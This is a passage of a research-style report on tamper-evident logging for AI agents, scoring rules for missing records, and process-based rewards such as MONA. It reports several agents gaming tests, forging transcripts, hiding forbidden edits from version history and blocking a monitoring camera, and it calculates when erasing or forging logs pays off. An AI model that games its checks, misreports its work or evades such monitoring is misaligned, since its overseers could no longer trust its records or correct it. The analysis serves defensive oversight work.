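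In a toy version with two-digit hashes, the log records a failed test run as 12, an edit to the tests as 47, an edit to the program as 15 and a passed test run as 30. It computes each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding 3 times the event's number, and keeping the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Event | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
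| 1 | Tests failed (12) | 0 × 7 + 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |
| 2 | Agent edited the tests (47) | 36 × 7 + 47 × 3 = 393 | 93 |
| 3 | Tests passed (30) | 93 × 7 + 30 × 3 = 741 | 41 |

Suppose the agent changes the second entry from 47 to 15, so that it seems to have fixed the program. Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 36 × 7 + 15 × 3 = 297, which gives 97 and doesn't match the stored 93. If the agent replaces 93 with 97, the third hash no longer matches, because 97 × 7 + 30 × 3 = 769 gives 69 and the log has 41. But the agent can also replace 41 with 69, and the chain of 36, 97 and 69 then passes every internal check.

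To catch this, someone else has to hold a copy of the last hash. If an *outside witness* received the number 41 when the program wrote the third entry, the 69 shows that the log was changed. The witness doesn't need to see the log. A *digital signature* also helps. The logging program marks each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the mark with a matching public key. The agent can then rewrite the chain only if it can use the secret key, so a signature adds little if the key is in a file the agent can read.

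### Cutting off the end

Deleting the last entry leaves the earlier hashes correct. Without its third entry, the toy log still has the hashes 36 and 93 and looks like a complete log of a shorter run. An agent that takes a shortcut late in a run could remove the evidence this way. A witness would detect the deletion only if it had received the third hash, 41.

Schneier and Kelsey's design deals with this by changing the key after each entry. At the start, the logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, then replaces that key with its hash and destroys the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but can't work out any earlier key. The trusted machine can work out every key from the first. When the log ends normally, the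 logging machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key.

Suppose the intruder deletes entries 81 to 100. It cannot forge replacements or add a valid closing entry after entry 80, because both require the key for entry 81. When the trusted machine receives the log, it finds no valid ending. Deleting the whole file would also be noticed, because the trusted machine received the first key and there should be a log to go with it. A crash could also leave a log without a closing entry, so a missing one shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

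This protection is *forward-secure*, which means it covers entries written before a takeover. After that, the intruder controls what the machine logs. If an AI agent takes a shortcut and then gains control of the logger, the evidence is already protected. If it gains control first, it can log a false account of the shortcut, although the log may already show how it gained control.

Developers can shorten the exposed period by having the logger report to the trusted machine more often. Schneier and Kelsey suggest basing the interval on how often takeovers are likely. They also describe logging machines that record each other's latest hashes, so that if an intruder rewrites one log, it no longer matches the hashes stored in the others. Developers who run many agents in parallel could do this easily.

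### Checking a very large log

An auditor checking a hash chain must go through every entry between two known points. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, avoid this by using a *Merkle tree*. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that the logger hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, the *tree head*, which changes if any record is changed.

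To prove that a record is in a log of four records, the logger supplies two other hashes, one for the record's neighbour and one for the other pair. The auditor combines them with the record and checks that the result matches the tree head. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed a 3 KB proof, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

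The tree also helps auditors detect when the end of a log has been cut off. The logger signs a new tree head after each event, and an auditor with an old head can demand proof that the current log begins with the same events that the old head covers. If the auditor holds the head of a seven-event log, and the logger has since cut the log back to three events and added five new ones, no such proof exists.

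This protection depends on someone asking for the proof. Crosby and Wallach warn that a log's operator can tamper undetected with an event if the operator knows nobody will audit it. The operator could also give different tree heads to different auditors, so auditors need to compare the ones they receive. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps people spot falsely issued website certificates, also uses signed tree heads. In its description of such logs, Google expects users to check that an entry is present, and a few dedicated auditors to download the whole dataset for more demanding checks. A company does not have a similar group of public users checking its agent logs, so it would have to arrange for auditors.

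### How much protection agents' logs have

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade the integrity of a log on four levels.

| Level | Name | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Changes to entries leave no sign |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry invalidates the links that follow |
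| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

A survey that mostly covers research papers found only two approaches with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that the framework writes itself, and one of these adds a checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log.

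A higher level doesn't always mean better protection against an agent. An append-only log on a server the agent can't reach is safer than a log signed with a key the agent can use, although the signed log ranks two levels higher. It also matters when the protection starts. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log shows only that nobody has changed it since the signing. Developers who sign the logs at the end of each run would certify whatever the agent had left in them.

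### A valid log can still be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the *integrity* of a log from its *completeness*. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the logger wrote them. It is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Hash chains and signatures protect only integrity.

Zhao proves this by comparing two worlds. In the first, an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. In the second, it does the same but also sends a third email without permission, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, and so are any hashes that a witness received. An auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both worlds, so the auditor can't determine whether every email had permission.

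The proof assumes that the agent or its operators can leave events out of the log and that no independent record would reveal the omission. Such a log can't prove on its own that the agent followed the rule, but it is still useful because a single authenticated violation proves that the agent broke it.

In one of Zhao's teaching examples, a firm's agent log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the logging system may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to find out which.

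Zhao supports this with an experiment by Dai and colleagues. They gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own record and then made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. They also kept a second log outside the harness, and comparing the two records exposed every falsification, because omitted replies appeared only in the outside log and fabricated sentences only in the harness's record.

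The hash chain found 0 of 28 because it detects only later changes, and nobody had made any. The comparison found all 28 in the researchers' easiest test, where they already knew what they had falsified. In a harder test on records they had not written the rules for, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records until the researchers extended the exemptions, partly after seeing those records. They then fixed every rule in advance and did 84 more runs with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations in those runs, with no false alarms. These results suggest that an outside log works well, at least for coding tasks that take a few minutes.

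Careful reading is a poor substitute for logs that cannot be altered. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and asked language models whether anyone had tampered with them. One model recognised 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, recognised 37% of the altered records.

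Some records are incomplete even though nobody has tried to hide anything. When SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply from the model, for example because it contains several tool calls, it records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software with one model.

### Where the second log has to be

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the harness falsified the record, but an agent can cause the same problem if it can change its harness or act where the harness doesn't monitor it. Claude Mythos Preview kept its forbidden edits out of the version history. Git, the most common version-control software, already chains its entries with hashes, but that doesn't help when an edit is never recorded.

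The ExploitGym agents that METR studied got false results into their transcripts during the runs. An append-only log would have preserved them. To expose the false results, developers need a record from the place where the commands actually ran.

In a similar experiment, Dai and colleagues altered the output of failing tests so that the model saw a pass and the harness recorded one. The outside log of messages to and from the model also showed a pass. But they had also logged every process on the machine, including the exit codes that programs return when they fail. This process log exposed the alteration in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, and it raised no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

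A second log is complete only if every action has to pass through it. The researchers enforced this in the 84 later runs by blocking all network access except through the logging software, and no outside connection succeeded. They also compared their log with the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and the two matched exactly. The provider's copy is useful as a check because neither the agent nor the company running it can change it, but it covers only what reached the model. The last tool result of a run usually isn't sent back to the model, so it is missing from that copy, and the log of processes shows only whether the command failed.

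### Why honesty may still lose

Suppose the developers get all of this right, so that every shortcut leaves a record and erasure never works. A shortcut that passes with probability 0.95 is then worth 0.95 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of passing runs that reviewers examine. Honest work is worth 0.60. Honesty pays only if

0.95 × (1 − *r*) < 0.60, which means *r* > 1 − 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.37

So reviewers have to examine more than about 37% of passing runs.

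The threshold depends heavily on how hard the task is. In the table, the shortcut's chance of passing stays at 0.95 while the honest attempt's chance varies.

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Review needed if a discovered shortcut scores 0 | Review needed if it scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 37% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 79% | 39% |
| 0 | Honesty can at best tie, at 100% | 50% |

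The last row describes the unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym. On these tasks, no amount of review makes honesty the better choice unless the developers also punish shortcuts or give credit for reporting that a task is impossible.

The last column shows that when logs are protected, a harsher penalty discourages the shortcut instead of encouraging erasure, and the developers need half as much review.

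These thresholds assume that a reviewer always recognises a shortcut in the log. If reviewers miss half of the shortcuts, the threshold in the original example rises from 37% to about 74%. If they recognise fewer than 37%, even reviewing every run isn't enough. An automated scanner can easily read every log, so the difficult part is recognising shortcuts reliably.

Protecting the log is worthwhile even below the threshold, because it preserves the evidence. At a 30% review rate, about 95 out of 100 shortcut attempts pass the check, and reviewers catch about 28 of those. The other 67 or so count as passes, but their records remain intact, so anyone who later learns what to look for can find them.

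The incentive also depends on what the agent believes about the log. At a 30% review rate, trying to erase the log still seems worthwhile to an agent that thinks it has more than about a 3.5% chance of success. Developers who have protected a log should therefore tell the agent so and give it reason to believe them.

### Costs, privacy and deletion

The extra computing time and storage seem modest. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, which included checking the call against the operator's rules and writing a signed, hash-chained record. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core in 2009. The outside log in Dai and colleagues' 84 later runs needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the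 records it checked, but took 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

Privacy is a harder problem, because an agent's log may contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords, and nobody can remove them from a copy that cannot be altered. A witness can help protect the log's integrity by holding a hash, without seeing the log itself. But checking completeness usually means having a second party record the events themselves. Zhao recommends that this second record contain only the fields needed to settle the question, with limits on who can access it and how long anyone keeps it. Schneier and Kelsey's design encrypts each entry separately, so the trusted machine can let an auditor read only some types of entry. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data-protection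 law, but they do not establish which privacy measures would leave the records good enough for an audit.

A company sometimes has to delete log entries, for instance because a retention period has ended. In a simple hash chain, a missing entry looks the same whether it was deleted lawfully or not. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the logger remove old events under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no others. The hashes stay in place, so the tree head doesn't change. A company can therefore keep an append-only log and still delete personal data, although someone may be able to recover short data, such as a phone number, from its hash by trying every possibility.

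### What Article 12 requires

Under *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and oversee its operation. For remote biometric identification, they must include specific details, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

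These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A related provision, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

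Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering or say who should write the log. Under this article alone, a company could let the agent's own harness keep the only record, in a file the agent can edit. Zhao objects that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even good technical logs fall short where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. The Act's logging duties also apply only to high-risk systems, which probably excludes most of the coding agents and test runs where researchers have seen tampering.

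## Should a missing record count against the agent?

Developers who cannot stop an agent from deleting its record can remove the benefit of doing so by failing every run whose record is missing, even if the run passed the check. In the worked example, erasing the record helped the agent because reviewers left the score unchanged when they found no record. But the stricter rule does not stop an agent from forging a record, and it fails some honest runs whose records were lost by accident.

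### Why silence looks bad

Economists arrived at a similar rule by studying what sellers tell buyers about their goods. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples who may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty.

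The same reasoning applies to agents that can delete a record but not forge one. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of run, which developers would value at 1, 2, 3 and 4 if they could read the records. They value a run without a record at the average for all such runs. If every agent deleted its record, that average would be 2.5, so agents with runs worth 3 or 4 would do better to keep theirs. The runs without records would then be worth 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so agents with runs worth 2 would keep their records too. Agents with runs worth 1 would then gain nothing by deleting their records, because developers would value any run without a record at 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

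Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything hidden is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters. This holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something. Developers likewise have to know that a record should exist before they can hold its absence against an agent.

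Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of these. Reviewers who have time to read only ten entries in a long log should therefore choose the ten themselves rather than rely on the agent's final report.

Unlike the buyers in these models, an automatic grader does not work out for itself what silence means, so developers have to program it to lower the score when the record is missing.

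### When accidents destroy records

Unravelling stops early if honest agents sometimes have no record to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the approach that grew out of this work, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

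Suppose accidents destroy 5% of the records in the four-level example, whatever the records contain, and agents with runs worth 1 delete theirs. The average value of a run without a record is then

(1 + 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 4)) / (1 + 3 × 0.05) ≈ 1.26

The worst agents now gain by deleting their records, because developers then value their runs at 1.26 instead of 1. Agents with runs worth 2 still keep their records. If accidents destroyed more than a third of the records, the average value of runs with missing records would rise above 2, and these agents would start deleting theirs too.

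Valuing every run without a record at 1 removes the gain from destroying records, but 1 is no longer the developers' best guess of what such a run is worth. Some of these runs are worth 4, and the rule deliberately undervalues them so that the worst agents can't be mistaken for better ones.

A log that turns up only after reviewers have found a problem should raise the suspicion that it had been withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider a similar case, in which managers speak up only after investors have learned of bad news from another source, to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. Investors can then infer that the managers had been withholding information.

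The ability to hide bad results can also change how an agent works. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a risky one worth 0 or 6 with equal probability. An observer pays the agent what the project seems to be worth. The agent has proof of the result half the time and can hide that proof.

If the observer expects the safe project and credits the agent with 4 when it shows nothing, the agent does better with the risky project. It shows a 6 when it can and otherwise gets 4, for an average of 4.5. Eventually the observer learns to expect the risky project and gives less credit when the agent shows nothing. The agent still chooses the risky project, but now averages 3. If the agent had no control over what the observer sees, it would choose the safe project, even if proof sometimes went missing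 at random. So developers who let agents hide failures may get riskier work as well as worse records.

### When the agent can forge a record

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that no one lies. If an agent can write a convincing false record, marking a run as failed because its record is missing gives the agent a reason to forge one. Sanchirico (2004) warns in *Evidence Tampering* that destroying evidence and fabricating it can be substitutes, so a rule against one can push people towards the other.

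The earlier condition for erasure also works for forgery if *q* is the probability that the false record convinces a reviewer and *c* is what the agent loses by writing it. At a 30% review rate, the agent gains by replacing the record of a shortcut if 0.285 × *q* > *c*. If *c* is 0.05, five times its value for deletion, the agent still gains if the false record would convince more than about 18% of reviewers.

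Agents already forge records, as the falsified transcripts from the ExploitGym incident show. Forgery is also worse for the developers than deletion, because they can at least see from a gap that something is missing, while a false entry can mislead everyone who reads it.

The rule therefore works best with records that an agent can delete but not forge, such as a log signed with a key the agent cannot use. The agent may still be able to delete the log, but it has no reason to if a run without a log counts as a failure. The rule does not catch events that were never logged, because they leave no gap.

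### How courts treat destroyed evidence

Lawyers call the destruction of evidence *spoliation*. Courts often respond with an *adverse inference*, in which the judge tells the jury that it may, or must, assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. This resembles the buyer's reasoning about the unlabelled box. American courts disagreed about whether to apply it to careless losses. According to Joseph's *Rule 37(e)* (2015), five federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference for negligence in at least some circumstances.

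In December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure settled when lost electronic information can count against a party to a lawsuit. The rule applies when a party should have kept the information for the lawsuit but lost it because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may tell the jury to presume the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or end the case, only if that party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information.

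The reason is the same ambiguity that stops unravelling. A careless company loses helpful and harmful emails alike, so the loss shows little about what they contained. The committee that drafted the rule wrote in a note that even gross negligence "does not logically support that inference" (quoted by the legal software company Logikcull). Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement*, likewise argues that the logic behind the inference loses its "backbone" without a motive to keep the information from someone.

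Courts usually have to infer intent from circumstances, such as when and how the party deleted the information and why it kept other material. In one case Allman describes, an executive had deleted emails and urged others to do the same, and the judge let the jury presume that the emails would have hurt the company. In another, the judge thought it "just as likely" that someone had approved a deletion through inattention, and found no intent.

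Courts have sometimes imposed the harshest sanction without finding intent. Joseph describes a lawsuit against General Motors in which the plaintiff destroyed the car, perhaps only through negligence, before the company could test it. An appeals court held that dismissal was justified because the company could no longer defend itself properly. Rule 37(e) does not affect such cases, because a car is not electronic information. Developers can similarly argue for failing a run that has no record, because they need not give credit for a run they cannot verify, whether or not the agent is to blame.

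### What a penalty for erasure achieves

Sanchirico notes that an adverse inference alone seems to leave people who destroy evidence no worse off than if they had kept it. The worked example gives a similar result if reviewers treat a missing record as a shortcut but examine only 30% of passing runs. A shortcut with its record erased is then worth 0.95 × 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.655, just below the 0.665 it would be worth with the record intact. If reviewers overlook even 4% of the gaps, erasing the record is again worth more than keeping it.

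Checking every run for its record leaves far more room for error. A program can do this cheaply because it only has to check whether the record is there and complete, not judge what the agent did. An agent that erases its record then loses its pass even if no reviewer would have looked at the run. Erasing the record benefits the agent only if the program and any later reviewers miss more than about 71% of missing or incomplete records.

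| What the agent does (30% of passes reviewed) | Missing records ignored | Missing records fail | Missing records fail, accidents destroy 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Shortcut, record kept | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.63 |
| Shortcut, record erased | 0.94 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The rule stops erasure but not the shortcut, which still earns more than honest work. A harsher penalty for erasure would not help. As developers raise the penalty from zero, the shortcut at first becomes less attractive, because an agent that takes it plans to erase the record and accept the penalty. Once the penalty reaches 0.275, taking the shortcut and erasing the record is worth only 0.665, and the agent does just as well by keeping the record. Beyond that point the agent no longer erases anything, so further increases have no effect.

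Sanchirico makes this argument about a manufacturer that chooses between a safe and an unsafe design and may later destroy its test reports. Punishing the destruction encourages safe design mainly by acting as a tax on manufacturers that would destroy the reports anyway. As the punishment grows, fewer manufacturers expect to incur it, so each further increase does less to encourage safe design.

A court trying to find out what happened also gets better evidence from every company that stops destroying reports. AI developers get the same benefit, even when the agent keeps taking shortcuts. To make honest work the better choice for the agent, developers still have to review more than about 37% of passing runs. Accidental losses do not change this threshold, because they reduce the value of honest work and of the unerased shortcut by the same 5%.

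### When is strict scoring fair?

If failing runs with missing records stops agents from erasing their records, nearly all the records that still go missing will be lost by accident. Developers will then be failing runs even though they know a missing record is little evidence of how the agent behaved. They may be tempted to excuse these runs, but if they excused all of them, agents would again have an incentive to erase their records.

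A passing run without a record can still earn partial credit without making the shortcut the better choice. If such a run scored 0.5 instead of 0, honest work would average 0.585 with 5% of records lost by accident, while a shortcut with its record erased would average 0.465. The same credit would be too generous on a hard task. If honest attempts passed only 20% of the time and reviewers examined every record, the agent would score highest by taking the shortcut and erasing the record.

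When a record is lost by accident, it is often better to run the task again, an option that courts rarely have. But developers shouldn't repeat every run that lacks a record, because an agent that does honest work but expects to fail could delete its record to get another attempt. One extra attempt would raise its chance of passing from 0.60 to 0.84. Developers can avoid this by repeating only passing runs whose records disappeared for a reason outside the agent's control, such as a disk failure. If they can trace every accidental loss to such a cause, one repeat raises the average for honest work from 0.57 to about 0.587.

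Strict scoring, which gives a zero to any run with a missing record, is easiest to defend in training, where a zero is not a finding of guilt. Developers do not need to prove intent, since training can reinforce erasure in an agent that never planned it. But strict scoring can favor the shortcut if accidents destroy the records of honest work more often. Honest work may take longer, which would expose it to more crashes. At a 40% review rate with no accidents, honest work is worth 0.60 and the shortcut 0.57. If crashes destroy the records of 20% of honest runs but only 5% of shortcuts, honest work falls to 0.48 and the shortcut to 0.54. The rule would then train the agent to take the shortcut, even though the same review rate would have prevented this without the crashes.

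In an evaluation, uneven losses can also distort comparisons between agents. If two agents are equally good but one uses a harness that loses 10% of its records, counting missing records as failures makes that agent look 10% worse. Some harnesses leave gaps far more often. SWE-agent, for example, leaves out rejected replies, so a rule that failed every incomplete record would fail many of its runs for that reason alone. Evaluators should measure how often their systems lose records before they hold a gap against an agent. They should also report runs without records separately from runs in which they found cheating, because readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the agent cheated or the harness crashed.

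## Does rewarding the process remove the incentive?

Rewarding the process can remove the incentive to erase records, but only if a judge scores each step as it happens and the score then stays fixed. If the judge reads a transcript after the run, the agent may gain by altering the transcript. The ExploitGym agents altered theirs because they expected such a check.

Rewarding the process still gives an agent a reason to delete its log if the judge relies on that log. Suppose an agent has to ask before it edits a shared file, and it edits the file without asking. If a judge is watching and deducts a point immediately, deleting the log later doesn't restore the point. But if the judge only reads the log that evening, the agent can avoid the deduction by deleting the log first.

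In the worked example, giving a failing grade to runs with missing records stopped the agent from erasing them, but the shortcut still earned more reward than honest work. A judge that assesses the process can also mark down the shortcut itself, but only if the judge recognises it.

### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for both kinds of reward. For a task x, steps z₁ to z_T and a final answer y, the outcome reward is

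R_out(x, y) = 1 if the verifier accepts y, and 0 otherwise

The process reward adds up a score for each step:

R_proc(x, z, y) = r₁(x, z₁) + r₂(x, z₁, z₂) + … + r_T(x, z₁, …, z_T)

The score for step t depends only on the task and the steps up to t, so nothing the agent does afterwards can change it. This is true in practice if the judge scores each step as the agent takes it. If the judge works from a stored copy of the steps, the formula looks the same, but the agent may have edited the copy.

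*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses a different distinction, in which every step has a reward under both kinds of supervision. Process supervision reveals each reward, while outcome supervision reveals only their total. An agent that maximises the total has the same best strategy in both cases, although it may learn that strategy more easily from the separate rewards. Scoring every step therefore doesn't by itself change what an agent can gain from a plan that spans several steps, such as taking a shortcut and later deleting the evidence.

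### What the mathematics experiments showed

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison, and used school arithmetic problems that a language model solved in written steps. It measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a correct answer had a *trace error*, meaning at least one wrong step on the way to it. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, and 19.8% of its correct answers had a trace error. A model trained on human-written solutions got a similar 22.3% wrong, but only 11.4% of its correct answers had a trace error. In one solution, a model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly worked out that someone uses 12 face masks in two days.

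The trace-error rates are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find the error, and 31.7% if one was enough. But the gap remained, with rates of 12.4% and 4.4%, when the researchers used a *reward model*, a second model that rates solutions, to choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

Mathematics is well suited to judging by outcome, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect a good result to be weaker evidence of good steps in other fields, where bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result. A coding agent's shortcut is an example of such behaviour.

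In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected far more step-by-step feedback on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single bad step can give an otherwise good solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.99 each give about 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to about 0.09.

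This reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution for 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. However, Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that step labels produce a better reward model, but not how an agent behaves when it is trained to score well on that reward model.

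Later work has also used process checks outside training. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a checker that tests the arithmetic and the sources of citations in answers to questions about financial reports, without using the correct answer. For training, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that process rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to exploit if designers specify them badly.

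### Why scoring the steps is not enough

Uesato and colleagues argue that rating individual actions avoids the incentive to tamper. Their example is an assistant that could make its users easier to please. Training that rewards overall satisfaction encourages the assistant to change what users want. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the rating of the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage that action.

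Rewarding the process removes the incentive only if each action gets credit for its own rating and nothing else. Uesato and colleagues did this in one of their training methods by treating each step as a separate episode and keeping the best of 96 candidates for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an action credit for later rewards, so an agent can learn to do something at step 10 because it improves the rating at step 40.

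In the worked example with 30% review, deleting the record of a shortcut adds 0.275 to the average reward at the end of the run. Suppose developers keep the final review and add a judge who scores every step. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the deletion would lower the average total reward only if the judge deducted more than 0.275 for it. A judge who thought the deletion was harmless tidying would deduct nothing, so training would keep reinforcing it.

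### How MONA works

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired strategy earns reward only if the agent takes at least two steps. Taking a shortcut and then erasing the evidence fits this definition when the shortcut would fail review if its record were intact.

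Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to.
3. Training adds this approval to any immediate reward and uses the sum to adjust how likely the agent is to take that action.
4. The agent takes its next action, and training treats it as a separate problem.

Let s_i and a_i be the state and action at step i. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximise

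r(s_i, a_i) + the expected sum of γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) over all later steps j

where γ is the discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the whole sum with the overseer's approval:

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve of a step that pays off much later. But it learns such a plan only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

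Farquhar and colleagues use the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action look good.

Under MONA, the final review no longer affects the reward for an earlier deletion. In the worked example, deleting the record then lowers the agent's reward by 0.01 with no gain to offset it, even if the overseer has never thought about erasure. The shortcut gets no credit for the eventual pass either, so training encourages it only if the overseer approves of it. But an overseer can undo this by mistake. If the overseer likes tidy folders and gives 0.05 for removing old files, training will encourage the agent to delete its logs.

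### The agent that blocks the camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in a small grid world where an agent can interfere with the camera that watches it. The grid has 16 cells, two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, but the agent gets a reward of 1 for every box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The camera points at the hole, and the run ends as soon as the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the run continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

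Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and earns a total reward of 0.94, while the route that blocks the camera takes 15 steps and earns 1.85. An agent that maximises its total reward will block the camera. This resembles Claude Mythos Preview keeping its forbidden edits out of the version history, because in both cases the agent prevents the evidence from being created and so has nothing to delete.

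The ordinary agent did learn to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Behaviour after training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

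The MONA agent might never have discovered that it could block the camera. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always blocked it and continued training with MONA. The agent switched to the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch.

Agents that optimised over more steps blocked the camera more often. When blocking it took two or three boxes instead of one, agents learned to do it only if they optimised further ahead. This suggests that letting an agent optimise somewhat further ahead may be safe if it would have to delete its records long before the review, but developers rarely know in advance how few steps an agent needs to cheat.

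The approval in these experiments was unrealistically good because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task perfectly and in the intended way. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

### Easy tests and coded summaries

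Two other experiments used language models, but on tasks with only two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

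In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4.

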